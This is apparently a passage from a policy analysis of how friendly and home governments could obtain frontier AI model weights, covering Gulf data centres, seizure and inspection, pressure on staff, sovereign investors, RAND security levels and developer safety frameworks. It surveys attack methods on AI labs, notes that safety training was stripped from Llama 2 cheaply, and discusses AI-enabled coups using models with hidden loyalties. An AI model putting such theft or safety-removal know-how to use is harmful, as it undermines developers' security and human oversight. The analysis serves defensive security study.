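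In Norway, by contrast, the landlord is private. In 2025 the Norwegian industrial group Aker and the British cloud company Nscale formed a joint venture to build an AI data centre near Narvik, where hydropower is cheap. That July, OpenAI announced it would be the first customer, and in September Microsoft agreed to rent capacity there for about $6.2 billion over five years. The site is still subject to Norwegian law and policing, though the state does not run it.

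| Site | Owner or builder | Operator | Frontier weights there? | Security terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Likely once it opens | Checks on customers; network security from Cisco |
| Microsoft's UAE data centres | Microsoft, with some capacity from G42 | Microsoft | Very probably | Outline of an agreement with G42; licence conditions in general terms |
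| Planned xAI site, Saudi Arabia | Humain and xAI | Not publicly clear | Likely if it opens | General conditions on chip exports |
| Narvik, Norway | Aker and Nscale | Nscale | Unknown | Little about model weights |

The published terms are mostly about who may use the computers. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers may use the Abu Dhabi campus, and the two governments promised stricter checks on customers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Cisco will supply "zero-trust" security, which checks every request on a network, including requests from machines already inside it. These measures don't settle what happens if the Emirati government wants to examine a server.

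American export rules also focus on customers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI but not Anthropic, have the same right. G42 has this right until 6 April 2027. It must then apply for new approval unless it has become an American company.

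The rule lets Emirati ministries freely buy the chips needed to run AI models, which makes stolen weights more useful to the host. It doesn't mention weights, but an earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the most advanced ones. The Trump administration dropped that earlier rule in May 2025.

### Seizure and inspection

A host government that sent police to seize the servers might not get a usable model. The operator could cut the connection and delete the encryption keys, and chips lose the data in their memory when they lose power. Some hardware can keep a model encrypted while it runs. The police would need to arrive without warning, keep the machines running and bring experts.

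Seizure would also harm the host. The UAE would have one model that was slowly going out of date, and Washington could stop the supply of chips by letting G42's approval expire. An open seizure would make more sense if relations had already collapsed, or if the United States had just cut the country off from American models.

Friendly democracies have emergency powers too. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. It feared the owner would move technology and production to China. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports of the company's chips and carmakers began to run short. The case shows how quickly a European government can intervene in a foreign-owned technology company, and how damaging retaliation can be. The Dutch did not take the technology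 for themselves, however, and an American company would probably get gentler treatment.

An inspection would attract less attention, because a fire inspector or customs officer has an ordinary reason to enter the building. Either could bring a technician to copy a disk or attach a device to a server.

War gives a host government more reasons to enter a data centre. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE. Emirati officials are now likely to spread the Stargate campus over several sites, according to The Straits Times. They are planning air defences and jamming equipment, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. These precautions are sensible, but they could bring the host's military much closer to the servers. After a strike, rescue crews need immediate access, and somebody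 has to remove the damaged machines. No public report suggests that the UAE took anything from Amazon's sites.

### Local staff under pressure

In late 2025 Microsoft had almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, from 40 countries, and nearly 100 of the employees were engineers. Most UAE residents are foreigners who need a visa to stay. The government can therefore put pressure on an Indian or British engineer as well as an Emirati one, so hiring only foreigners would not remove the risk.

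The UAE has also imprisoned a citizen of a close partner. In May 2018 it arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who was researching its security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying for Britain, a charge that he and the British government denied. The president pardoned him a few days after the sentencing.

Democracies can also pressure a foreign company through its local staff. In March 2016 Brazilian police arrested Diego Dzodan, Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drugs case. WhatsApp said it could not provide information it did not have. A judge ordered Dzodan's release the next day.

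Police arrested Dzodan even though he could not give them the messages, so restricting access can protect data but may not keep employees from being arrested. A developer could similarly let local technicians replace broken parts while keeping the encryption keys and administrator accounts abroad. A technician could still attach a device for somebody else. Cameras and a second person would make that harder, and so make the technician safer.

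No public case shows a government pressing staff at a Gulf data centre to hand over model weights. The Alfozan case is not an example, because it concerned OpenAI's headquarters and prosecutors did not allege that Saudi Arabia had directed Alfozan.

### Leaks to a third country

A host can endanger a developer's secrets without wanting them for itself. In the early 1990s, American officials discovered that Country E, the ally in the 1996 GAO statement that was not known to have spied on the United States, had lost American technology on a large scale. Cooper reported one agency's conclusion that the networks passing on technology would take time to eradicate and that security there would be limited for several years. He also asked what would happen if investors from Country E owned an American defence contractor and brought its technology home.

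American officials have had similar worries about G42 and China. The CIA considered the company a serious security threat in 2023, according to Quartz. In 2024, under pressure from the Biden administration, G42 removed its Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments. In its final days the administration still considered denying the UAE American chips because of the country's close ties with China. The New Arab, drawing on Reuters, reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud remained active in the UAE, and that a ring smuggling AI chips to China had operated from several countries, including the UAE. In July 2025 American officials were still discussing whether to cut off G42's direct access to chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). A year later the Commerce Department let G42 buy the chips without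 a licence.

Nobody has publicly shown that G42 passed a model to China. The published case against the company rests largely on press accounts of intelligence assessments. G42 also has a reason not to pass one on, since it would lose its chip supply if the US government caught it. In Country E, the officials responsible for security often lost to business interests, whereas G42's business now depends on satisfying American security officials.

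The checks work better for chips than for models, however. The Federal Register notes that the Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help monitor sensitive goods. An inspector can count servers and notice if one is missing, but a count won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the originals stay in place. A host could therefore account for every chip and still leak a model, either deliberately or because Chinese spies found its data centres easier to enter than American ones.

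### What sovereign investors receive

Some of the same governments own shares in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. IEEE ComSoc reported that MGX also invested in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres in the United States. In 2026 MGX raised $49 billion for an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. In February 2026 Humain announced a $3 billion investment in xAI, three months after the two companies announced their joint data centre.

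Most of the terms of these investments are not public. Large investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see accounts and budgets, and sometimes a board seat or the right to observe board meetings. No sovereign fund is publicly known to have a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic, or early access to either company's models.

In 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

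An investor can have influence without formal rights. In a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, though he still favoured seeking their money.

The Saudi AI company Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). Even an investment that carries no technical rights could therefore give the Saudi government a data centre it can enter or employees it can pressure.

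In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, reviews deals that would give a foreigner control of an American company. If the company has sensitive technology or personal data, the committee can also review a smaller stake that comes with any of the following:

- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- access to technical information that is not public
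- a part in important decisions about the technology or data

CFIUS can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal. CFIUS generally has no authority over a smaller stake with none of these rights, or over an ordinary contract to rent a foreign data centre. The July 2026 export rule also reduced some of the filings that Emirati investors must make, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026). Britain requires investors to notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a company doing certain kinds of AI work.

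These reviews work only if officials are willing to use them. In the July rule, the government also promised to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had invested $2 billion using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family. This conflict of interest is worth investigating, but it does not show that the investment caused the rule.

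### The case for building abroad

Electricity is one good reason to build in the Gulf. Developers often wait years for a large grid connection in the United States, while the Abu Dhabi campus would have nuclear, solar and gas power.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also stressed speed of service, because nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. A signal takes about 16 milliseconds to cover that distance through optical fibre, and about 55 to cover the roughly 11,000 kilometres from Virginia to Abu Dhabi. A chatbot user who waits several seconds for an answer would hardly notice the difference, though it could matter more in a spoken conversation or for a robot.

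Supporters also value the alliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for the American campaign against Iran. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the UAE had promised to pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* explains that Gulf states became early partners because they combine money, geopolitical urgency, centralised government and commercial appeal to American companies.

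Drawing the UAE away from China is probably the strongest argument for the UAE project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and its ties with Chinese suppliers were close enough for this to be a real concession. The same argument would be much weaker for Norway. Even in the UAE, it supports selling chips and cloud services more than storing the most capable weights there. A slightly older model might be enough to keep a ministry from buying a Chinese one, and would be a smaller loss if somebody copied it.

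Supporters say strong safeguards make the risk acceptable. The Emirati ambassador to Washington called the 2025 arrangement a new "Gold Standard" for protecting models, chips and data, according to Fortune (2025). American companies will operate the data centres. Microsoft and G42 also have a binding agreement, written in consultation with both governments, to meet or exceed American standards on physical security, cybersecurity, technology transfer and customer checks. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025).

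These safeguards should make smuggling and careless security less likely. They offer less protection against the Emirati state, because a contract between two companies cannot stop a government from using its own laws and police. Hancock reports that G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale would put OpenAI's landlord under American majority ownership, but the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi.

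## What AI security frameworks say about friendly and home governments

Published threat models for AI, which set out the attackers a developer's defences should stop, seldom mention friendly governments. The omission can mean different things. A company that explicitly rules out defending against employees who work for a state has considered the risk and set it aside. A framework that calls for defences against any well-funded intelligence service covers the French and Israeli services without naming them. If a framework discusses only attacks from abroad, it is unclear whether it covers the developer's own government.

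### RAND's "foreign nation"

RAND's 2024 study supplied the scale that much of the later work uses. The scale grades operations rather than countries, so the threat model includes allied intelligence services, although RAND does not single them out.

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly excludes the home government. RAND gave six reasons why its estimates might understate the threat, and the last was that most of its analysis of states "assumes an attempt by a foreign nation to surreptitiously exfiltrate model weights". The word "foreign" excludes the developer's own government, and "surreptitiously" excludes any government that openly demands a copy, including a host government that sends police to the data centre. RAND then warned about intelligence services with a history of operating at home, but it did not name any such countries, estimate how much harder the developer's task would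 be or set a separate security level for developers in that position.

The warning arguably applies to the United States as well as to dictatorships. In the mid-1970s, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the FBI had repeatedly broken into the offices of domestic political groups, and that three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams over 30 years, in a programme called SHAMROCK. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and American agencies have arguably changed since then, but the law regulates secret cooperation without ending it. In 2008, Yahoo lost a challenge in a secret court to government demands for its users' data.

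#### Approved access and armed soldiers

RAND's appendix lists 38 attack methods, the last of which is "organizationally approved access", meaning access that some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly allow. RAND classifies it as human intelligence, alongside bribery and extortion, and says an attacker might pay the organisation, often covertly. The only example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor traffic at internet providers with a court's permission.

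"Approved" overstates providers' cooperation with Carnivore, because at least one, EarthLink, fought the FBI over it in court and lost. SHAMROCK would have been a better example of leaders who agreed. The definition does not clearly cover a company that obeys an order unwillingly and is forbidden to discuss it, which is how compelled access often works.

RAND's main example of a military takeover also involves a country's own forces. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND considered a takeover fairly easy for a state but enormously damaging to the state itself, because it would probably provoke serious retaliation. This reasoning makes sense for a foreign army, but it is much less clear who would retaliate against a government that sent soldiers to a building in its own capital.

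Other entries mention the home government in passing. RAND was "particularly concerned" about accounts that let a few people, for example in a company's legal department or in law enforcement, reach all the encryption keys for compliance or in an emergency. Such accounts bypass many other defences, and some of the people who hold them know little about security. In another example, American border officers pressured an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory into letting them search his NASA phone when he came home from Chile. Officers could make the same demand of an AI researcher returning from a conference with a company laptop.

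### How much of the evidence is American

RAND used four figures to show how much powerful states invest in hacking, and two of them describe the United States. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the Pentagon allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. The other two figures describe China and North Korea. The FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and North Korea spent an estimated $400 million to $800 million.

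The figure of 231 is the only count of actual operations. The Washington Post took it from a secret intelligence budget leaked by Snowden, and reported that nearly three-quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. That leaves about 60 operations against other targets, but the figure does not show how many of those targets were companies or were in allied countries.

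RAND's appendix gives real cases for most of the attack methods it lists. Roughly a dozen of these cases involve an American agency as the actual or suspected operator. They include EternalBlue, a Windows flaw that the NSA reportedly found and kept secret for years, and a stock of CIA zero-days, leaked in 2017, for phones, routers and web browsers. RAND also cites Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, several times without saying who was responsible. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel.

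The American share varies greatly with the method:

| Method in RAND's appendix | Examples | Governments involved |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate backdoors in security products and standards | 8 | American agencies in five, once with West Germany; Russia in one; none named in two |
| Human intelligence | 10 | China, Cuba, Russia or the Soviet Union in nine; the United States, through Carnivore, in one |

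Of the five cases, only Crypto AG is a confirmed American backdoor, and the NSA's role in the other four is alleged or hypothetical. Even so, someone who read only this part of the appendix would worry mainly about the US government.

In the part on human intelligence, RAND lists only rivals' spies, so somebody who read just that part would conclude that friendly services do not recruit insiders. RAND could have cited Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, or Ahmad Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia inside Twitter. The list might mislead a developer's security team about whom to look for, even though the defences RAND recommends against insiders would apply to any government's recruit.

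The appendix's examples also depend on what has leaked, so they are good evidence that states can do these things but don't reliably show which states do them most.

RAND drew partly on people with inside knowledge for its judgements about the most advanced attacks. Six of its 32 interviewees were national security officials who specialised in information security, and RAND also thanked Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

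### What changed in 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five operational capacities unchanged in their study of algorithmic insights, but their main text does not repeat the warning about intelligence services that operate at home. Their list of 44 attack methods also omits organizationally approved access and deliberate backdoors in access controls.

The omission probably does not mean that RAND changed its view. The new security levels build on the old ones, and one criterion for listing a method was that it differed from the 2024 version or needed updating to reflect new insights. The list also omits password guessing, which is as common as ever. Still, the newer study contains less about the home government than the older one.

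The newer study does include an example of a friendly government stealing secrets for economic gain. In 2004, Australian intelligence officers posing as aid workers renovated government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and planted listening devices in the cabinet room. The two countries were negotiating over oil and gas worth billions of dollars. Australia had led the peacekeeping force in East Timor a few years earlier.

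Australia has never officially confirmed the bugging. The account comes mainly from a former intelligence officer known as Witness K, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to reveal secret information. His prosecution makes the account more believable, since Australia would have had little reason to prosecute him for an invented story. The method would suit a developer's conference room equally well, because builders have a plausible reason to be there.

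In another of the new examples, scientists who attended a conference in Houston received CDs in the post that contained the proceedings and malware from a hacking team called the Equation Group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say who the team worked for, but many researchers link it to the NSA. If they are right, an American agency used an academic conference in the United States to target foreign scientists, and it could do the same with an AI conference.

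The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how seriously to take such methods. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the cost. Most of those who had worked in intelligence thought them essential against states. The people from intelligence may be used to excessive caution, but they also know more about what intelligence services do.

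In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require assistance from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advised developers that might need the top level to explore partnerships with that community early, because the buildings and staff vetting can take years. In the United States, the community includes the NSA and the FBI, which are both on RAND's own list of examples. A developer that followed this advice might therefore involve them in designing its defences.

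The SL5 Task Force, a group of security specialists, began work in 2025 on designs that could make the top security level, SL5, practical. In principle, the designs are meant to defend against any OC5 operation, whichever government is behind it. A design that achieved this would be a serious obstacle to British or Israeli spies as well as Chinese ones, but it would not necessarily stop a government that had helped to build it.

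### What developers have promised

Anthropic's safety policy used to set stricter rules for more dangerous models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The 2025 version required ASL-3 models to be "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". It left protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company to ASL-4, a stricter standard that would come later.

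On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reworded a footnote so that its ASL-3 security rules did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any "state-compromised" ones. The earlier footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

A state-compromised insider is an employee who works for any government. The standard therefore excluded an engineer recruited by France or Saudi Arabia, just as it excluded one recruited by China or secretly working for the FBI. The change matters most for clumsy recruits. Abouammo, who offered the Saudi aide's watch for sale, was not a highly sophisticated agent, so the old footnote would arguably have kept someone like him within the standard, whereas the new one excluded him.

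The footnote limited what Anthropic promised, but it does not show that the company had stopped defending itself against such people. Many ordinary controls on staff access would hinder a spy even if no policy mentioned spies. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing the exclusion, since a company that promises "strong security" without naming any attackers is harder to hold to account.

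The footnote is no longer a guide to the company's commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has a different structure. It sets out recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports with provisions for outside review, and puts its notes on the ASLs in an appendix.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale directly, recommending protection at about SL2 for some dangerous abilities and up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The higher level is meant to stop state services, so the framework covers allied ones without mentioning them. It also adopts RAND's assumption that the thief is foreign and works in secret.

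The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the kinds of controls that a dangerous model would need, including threat modelling, restricted access and independent audits, but does not name the countries those controls should stop. It does not exclude friendly governments, but it does not clearly cover them either. Outsiders would need to see OpenAI's internal threat model to know whether its security staff had considered an ally as a possible attacker.

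Anthropic's Dario Amodei has discussed friendly governments more openly than these frameworks do. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists the actors most likely to use powerful AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, but the list also includes democracies with advanced AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Amodei wrote that the governments of those undemocratic countries could in principle expropriate the data centres, though he worried about this less than about China. The essay is about the misuse of power in general and does not commit Anthropic's security team to anything.

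Amodei's post of November 2026 committed the company to delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary access to the weights or search meeting rooms for microphones, but not to build the isolated facilities that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe for their highest level. The delay is therefore more likely to help against an opportunistic insider than against a patient intelligence service, friendly or not.

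### Official guidance and the House hearing

Much of the official advice on protecting AI comes from agencies that also spy, or work closely with those that do. The NSA's AI Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with two other American agencies, including the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain (part of GCHQ), Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance tells organisations to isolate the storage of model weights and restrict access to them, and describes the attackers as malicious actors without naming countries.

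Developers have no good reason to ignore this advice just because these agencies wrote it. Isolated storage would obstruct the NSA as well as other attackers, and independent engineers can check whether the recommendations make sense. After the random-number generator affair, they should check any recommended cryptography especially carefully. But developers shouldn't expect these agencies to publish warnings about their own operations.

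American policy documents are often less neutral about who the attackers are. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI describes them as foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department has used that term in its rules on technology supply chains for China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The memorandum does not have to follow that list, but few readers would take "foreign adversary" to mean France or the United Arab Emirates.

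Congress has also concentrated on China. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. China may well be the right priority for agencies with limited staff. But less than three months later, the FBI arrested OpenAI's Abdulrahman Alfozan, whose alleged foreign contacts were in Saudi Arabia. Whether or not anyone there had directed him, a security team that had prepared only for China would not have been watching for contacts with Saudi Arabia.

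| Document | Attackers it describes | Friendly foreign governments | Home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Five grades of operation, regardless of nationality | Covered but not named as a group | Mostly outside the analysis, with a warning |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | The same five grades | Covered, with an Australian example | No warning in the main text |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Mainly non-state attackers | Targeted operations and recruited insiders excluded | Insiders excluded by the same wording |
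| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | RAND's levels, up to about SL4 | Covered through RAND's scale | Silent |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Lists controls, not countries | Silent | Silent |
| NSA and partners' guidance, 2024 | Malicious actors | Silent | Silent |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Foreign adversaries | Outside the term's usual meaning | Excluded by the word "foreign" |

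### Who could carry out the most serious attacks

Some countries that these documents do not name also have strong hackers. In *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British research organisation, sorted 15 countries into three tiers. It put the United States alone in the first tier. The second contained Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Israel, as well as China and Russia. Iran and North Korea, which appear in most American lists of threats, were in the third.

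The National Cyber Power Index, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in 2022, used a different method, scoring 30 countries on both their abilities and their apparent intentions. Its top ten, in order, were the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, South Korea, Vietnam, France and Iran. Five of these are treaty allies of the United States. Israel did not make the top ten, probably more because it publishes little about its abilities than because it lacks them.

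Both comparisons are a few years old and measure much more than the ability to steal from a company. Countries also gain points for protecting their own networks and, in Harvard's index, for shaping international rules. A high rank does not show that a country would attack an ally, and a country with a modest rank may still steal enormous sums, as North Korea has done with cryptocurrency. The rankings are therefore a rough guide to which countries could mount an OC4 or OC5 operation, but developers need other evidence to judge which would want to.

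Even as a rough guide, the two rankings fit poorly with a threat model limited to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For an American developer, the London institute's top two tiers contain two rivals, five friendly countries and the United States itself. For a developer in Paris, the United States, which tops both rankings, is a friendly foreign country, and it may also host the computers the developer rents.

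## The reasons for leaving these attackers out, and how well they hold

AI security planners rarely explain why they leave friendly governments out, so outsiders have to infer most of the reasons from what they write about China and what help they want from Washington. Five reasons seem plausible, some much stronger than others.

### A friend would do less harm

Writers who want better AI security tend to describe harms that only a rival would cause. In *Lock down the labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that developers could not keep out North Korea, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China could use stolen models to strengthen its armed forces, attack American infrastructure,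 get around limits on its chip supply and undercut American companies on price. Only the last of these seems like something a friendly government such as France's would do. A planner with limited money could reasonably concentrate on thefts that might matter in a war.

However, others can steal a model from a friendly government that has a copy. In 2016 hackers took about 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the American F-35 fighter, from a small Australian defence contractor that still used default passwords. China had already stolen many of the F-35's designs by breaking into the less secure companies on the project and using their access to reach others, according to Jeffrey Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). A government that had stolen a model would be in a worse position than those contractors, because it could not ask the developer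 for help protecting the copy. It would also be unlikely to warn the developer if the copy leaked.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and a friendly government that has stolen its weights each have a 10% chance per year of losing them to China, and that these chances are independent. The friendly government's theft then raises China's chance of getting the weights that year from 10% to 19%.

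American agencies have lost dangerous secrets too. In 2017 an unidentified group published a set of NSA hacking tools, including EternalBlue. The WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States linked to North Korea, used EternalBlue and disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Prosecutors said he had about 50 terabytes of data, as much as 25 copies of a two-terabyte model.

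#### Misuse at home

A home government could also use a model against its own citizens. Between 1967 and 1973 the NSA kept a watch list of Americans whose international communications it wanted to read, including Martin Luther King and Frank Church, the senator who later led the inquiry into the intelligence agencies. The NSA needed people to read the messages, which limited how many Americans it could follow. A few officials with their own copy of a capable model would not have that limit, and no developer could see what they were doing. The model's safety training would not stop them for long. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a Meta model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars.

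*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much worse possibility. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and some have failed because people refused. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. The paper argues that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into its models. A small group in a company or government could also have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. A secret government copy of an unreleased model would be a step towards such access.

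Aschenbrenner makes the opposite case in *IV. The Project*, another essay in his series. His main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that the US government will take charge of the most advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with developers and cloud companies. But he also thinks this is the least bad option. He worries that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could overthrow the government. In his view, AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test, whereas the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have "withstood the test of hundreds of years".

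Both sides fear company leaders, and Davidson and his co-authors also want governments to oversee AI projects more closely. Their main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is whether the old checks on a government would survive. Aschenbrenner relies partly on generals who refuse illegal orders, but a leader with obedient AI systems would not need those generals. He could fairly reply that no army is close to replacing its soldiers with AI, and that someone has to be in charge. The coup scenario is speculative, and nobody has shown that any democratic government is planning a coup.

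Even if Aschenbrenner is right, his argument supports an acknowledged national project that Congress funds and can investigate. It gives almost no support to an agency secretly obtaining its own copy, because Congress and the courts might not know the copy exists. The claim that friends do less harm is therefore fairly convincing for an ordinary ally, leaks aside, but much weaker for the home government, which has more power over the developer's country than any foreign thief has.

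### A state that can arrest people will get in anyway

The computer scientist James Mickens expressed this view in a humorous essay, *This World of Ours* (2014). He divided attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. He recommended a good password against everyone else and thought nothing would help against the Mossad. A home government has even more options, since it can jail an engineer or send police to the data centre. On this view, a developer should spend its money defending against attackers it can stop.

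This argument would also exclude China. Security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). At that level, neither company could reliably stop a serious operation by any capable state. Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, but its own August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days "out of scope". Yet nobody concludes from this that developers should stop planning for China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, wants them to strengthen their defences urgently.

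A defence that eventually fails can still delay an attacker. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures in March 2026, a judge blocked some of them 17 days later. A developer that could hold off a demand for its weights for that long would have a chance to get a ruling before the government obtained them.

Defences also make attacks expensive. Ladish points out that a zero-day can cost millions of dollars to develop, and that every use risks letting the victim find and fix the flaw. Even the best agencies therefore have to choose their targets selectively. If an agency cannot copy a model quietly, it may have to arrest somebody or order the company to hand the model over, and more people will know what it did. Public knowledge sometimes changes the outcome, as it did when Britain withdrew its first order to Apple.

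These benefits are smaller in a country without independent courts or newspapers. The law also limits how a company can delay its government, since hiding servers from a court order may put it in contempt. Most of the delay therefore has to come from legal challenges and from ordinary security already in place before the order. A developer cannot keep its own government out forever, but it can still care whether getting in takes an afternoon or a month.

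### The home government acts lawfully

A security team has no mandate to overrule an elected legislature. If the law lets an agency demand a customer's messages, the company's lawyers should check the order and its engineers should comply. Listing the agency as an attacker alongside Chinese hackers would confuse staff and might encourage one of them to obstruct an investigation.

That is a good argument about valid orders, but an order can look valid for years before a court rejects it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began approving the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it. If an agency took model weights under an order based on a similar mistake, a ruling nine years later would be no use to the developer.

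Officials also misuse lawful systems for private reasons. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed 12 cases from the previous decade of people deliberately misusing the agency's surveillance powers, several of them to spy on partners or spouses. On his first day with access, one man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. These are only the cases the agency found, though 12 is a small number for such a large organisation. An AI developer's records of private conversations would be at least as tempting to misuse.

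Criminals can exploit a company's habit of obeying the police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who sent forged emergency requests in the name of law enforcement. Emergency requests come without a court order, so the companies had only the sender's word. A developer needs a way to check that an official is genuine, and its staff are more likely to create such a check if they have considered government requests as a possible means of attack.

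The lawfulness argument does not help at all with foreign friends, whose thefts are crimes under American law.

### Developers need the state's help

AI companies already rely heavily on people from the agencies. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
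|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Not everyone in them came from an intelligence agency, but several senior advisers did. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cybersecurity at the NSA. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also recruited from American intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces".

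The companies have good reasons to hire these people. Anthropic reported in a filing before its stock market listing that applicants with false identities have targeted it, and warned that governments could put pressure on staff after they join. Someone who used to recruit agents will recognise such an approach sooner than most engineers would.

A former officer is not an agent of their old employer, and no public evidence suggests that any of these people are still acting for theirs. But American intelligence staff make a lifelong promise not to reveal classified methods, so the person who best knows how the NSA would attack a developer may be barred from writing it down. Former officers may also find it strange to treat their old colleagues as attackers. Friendly governments also hire former American intelligence staff. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military operatives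 admitted helping the UAE to hack computers, including some in the United States, and agreed to pay about $1.7 million to avoid prosecution.

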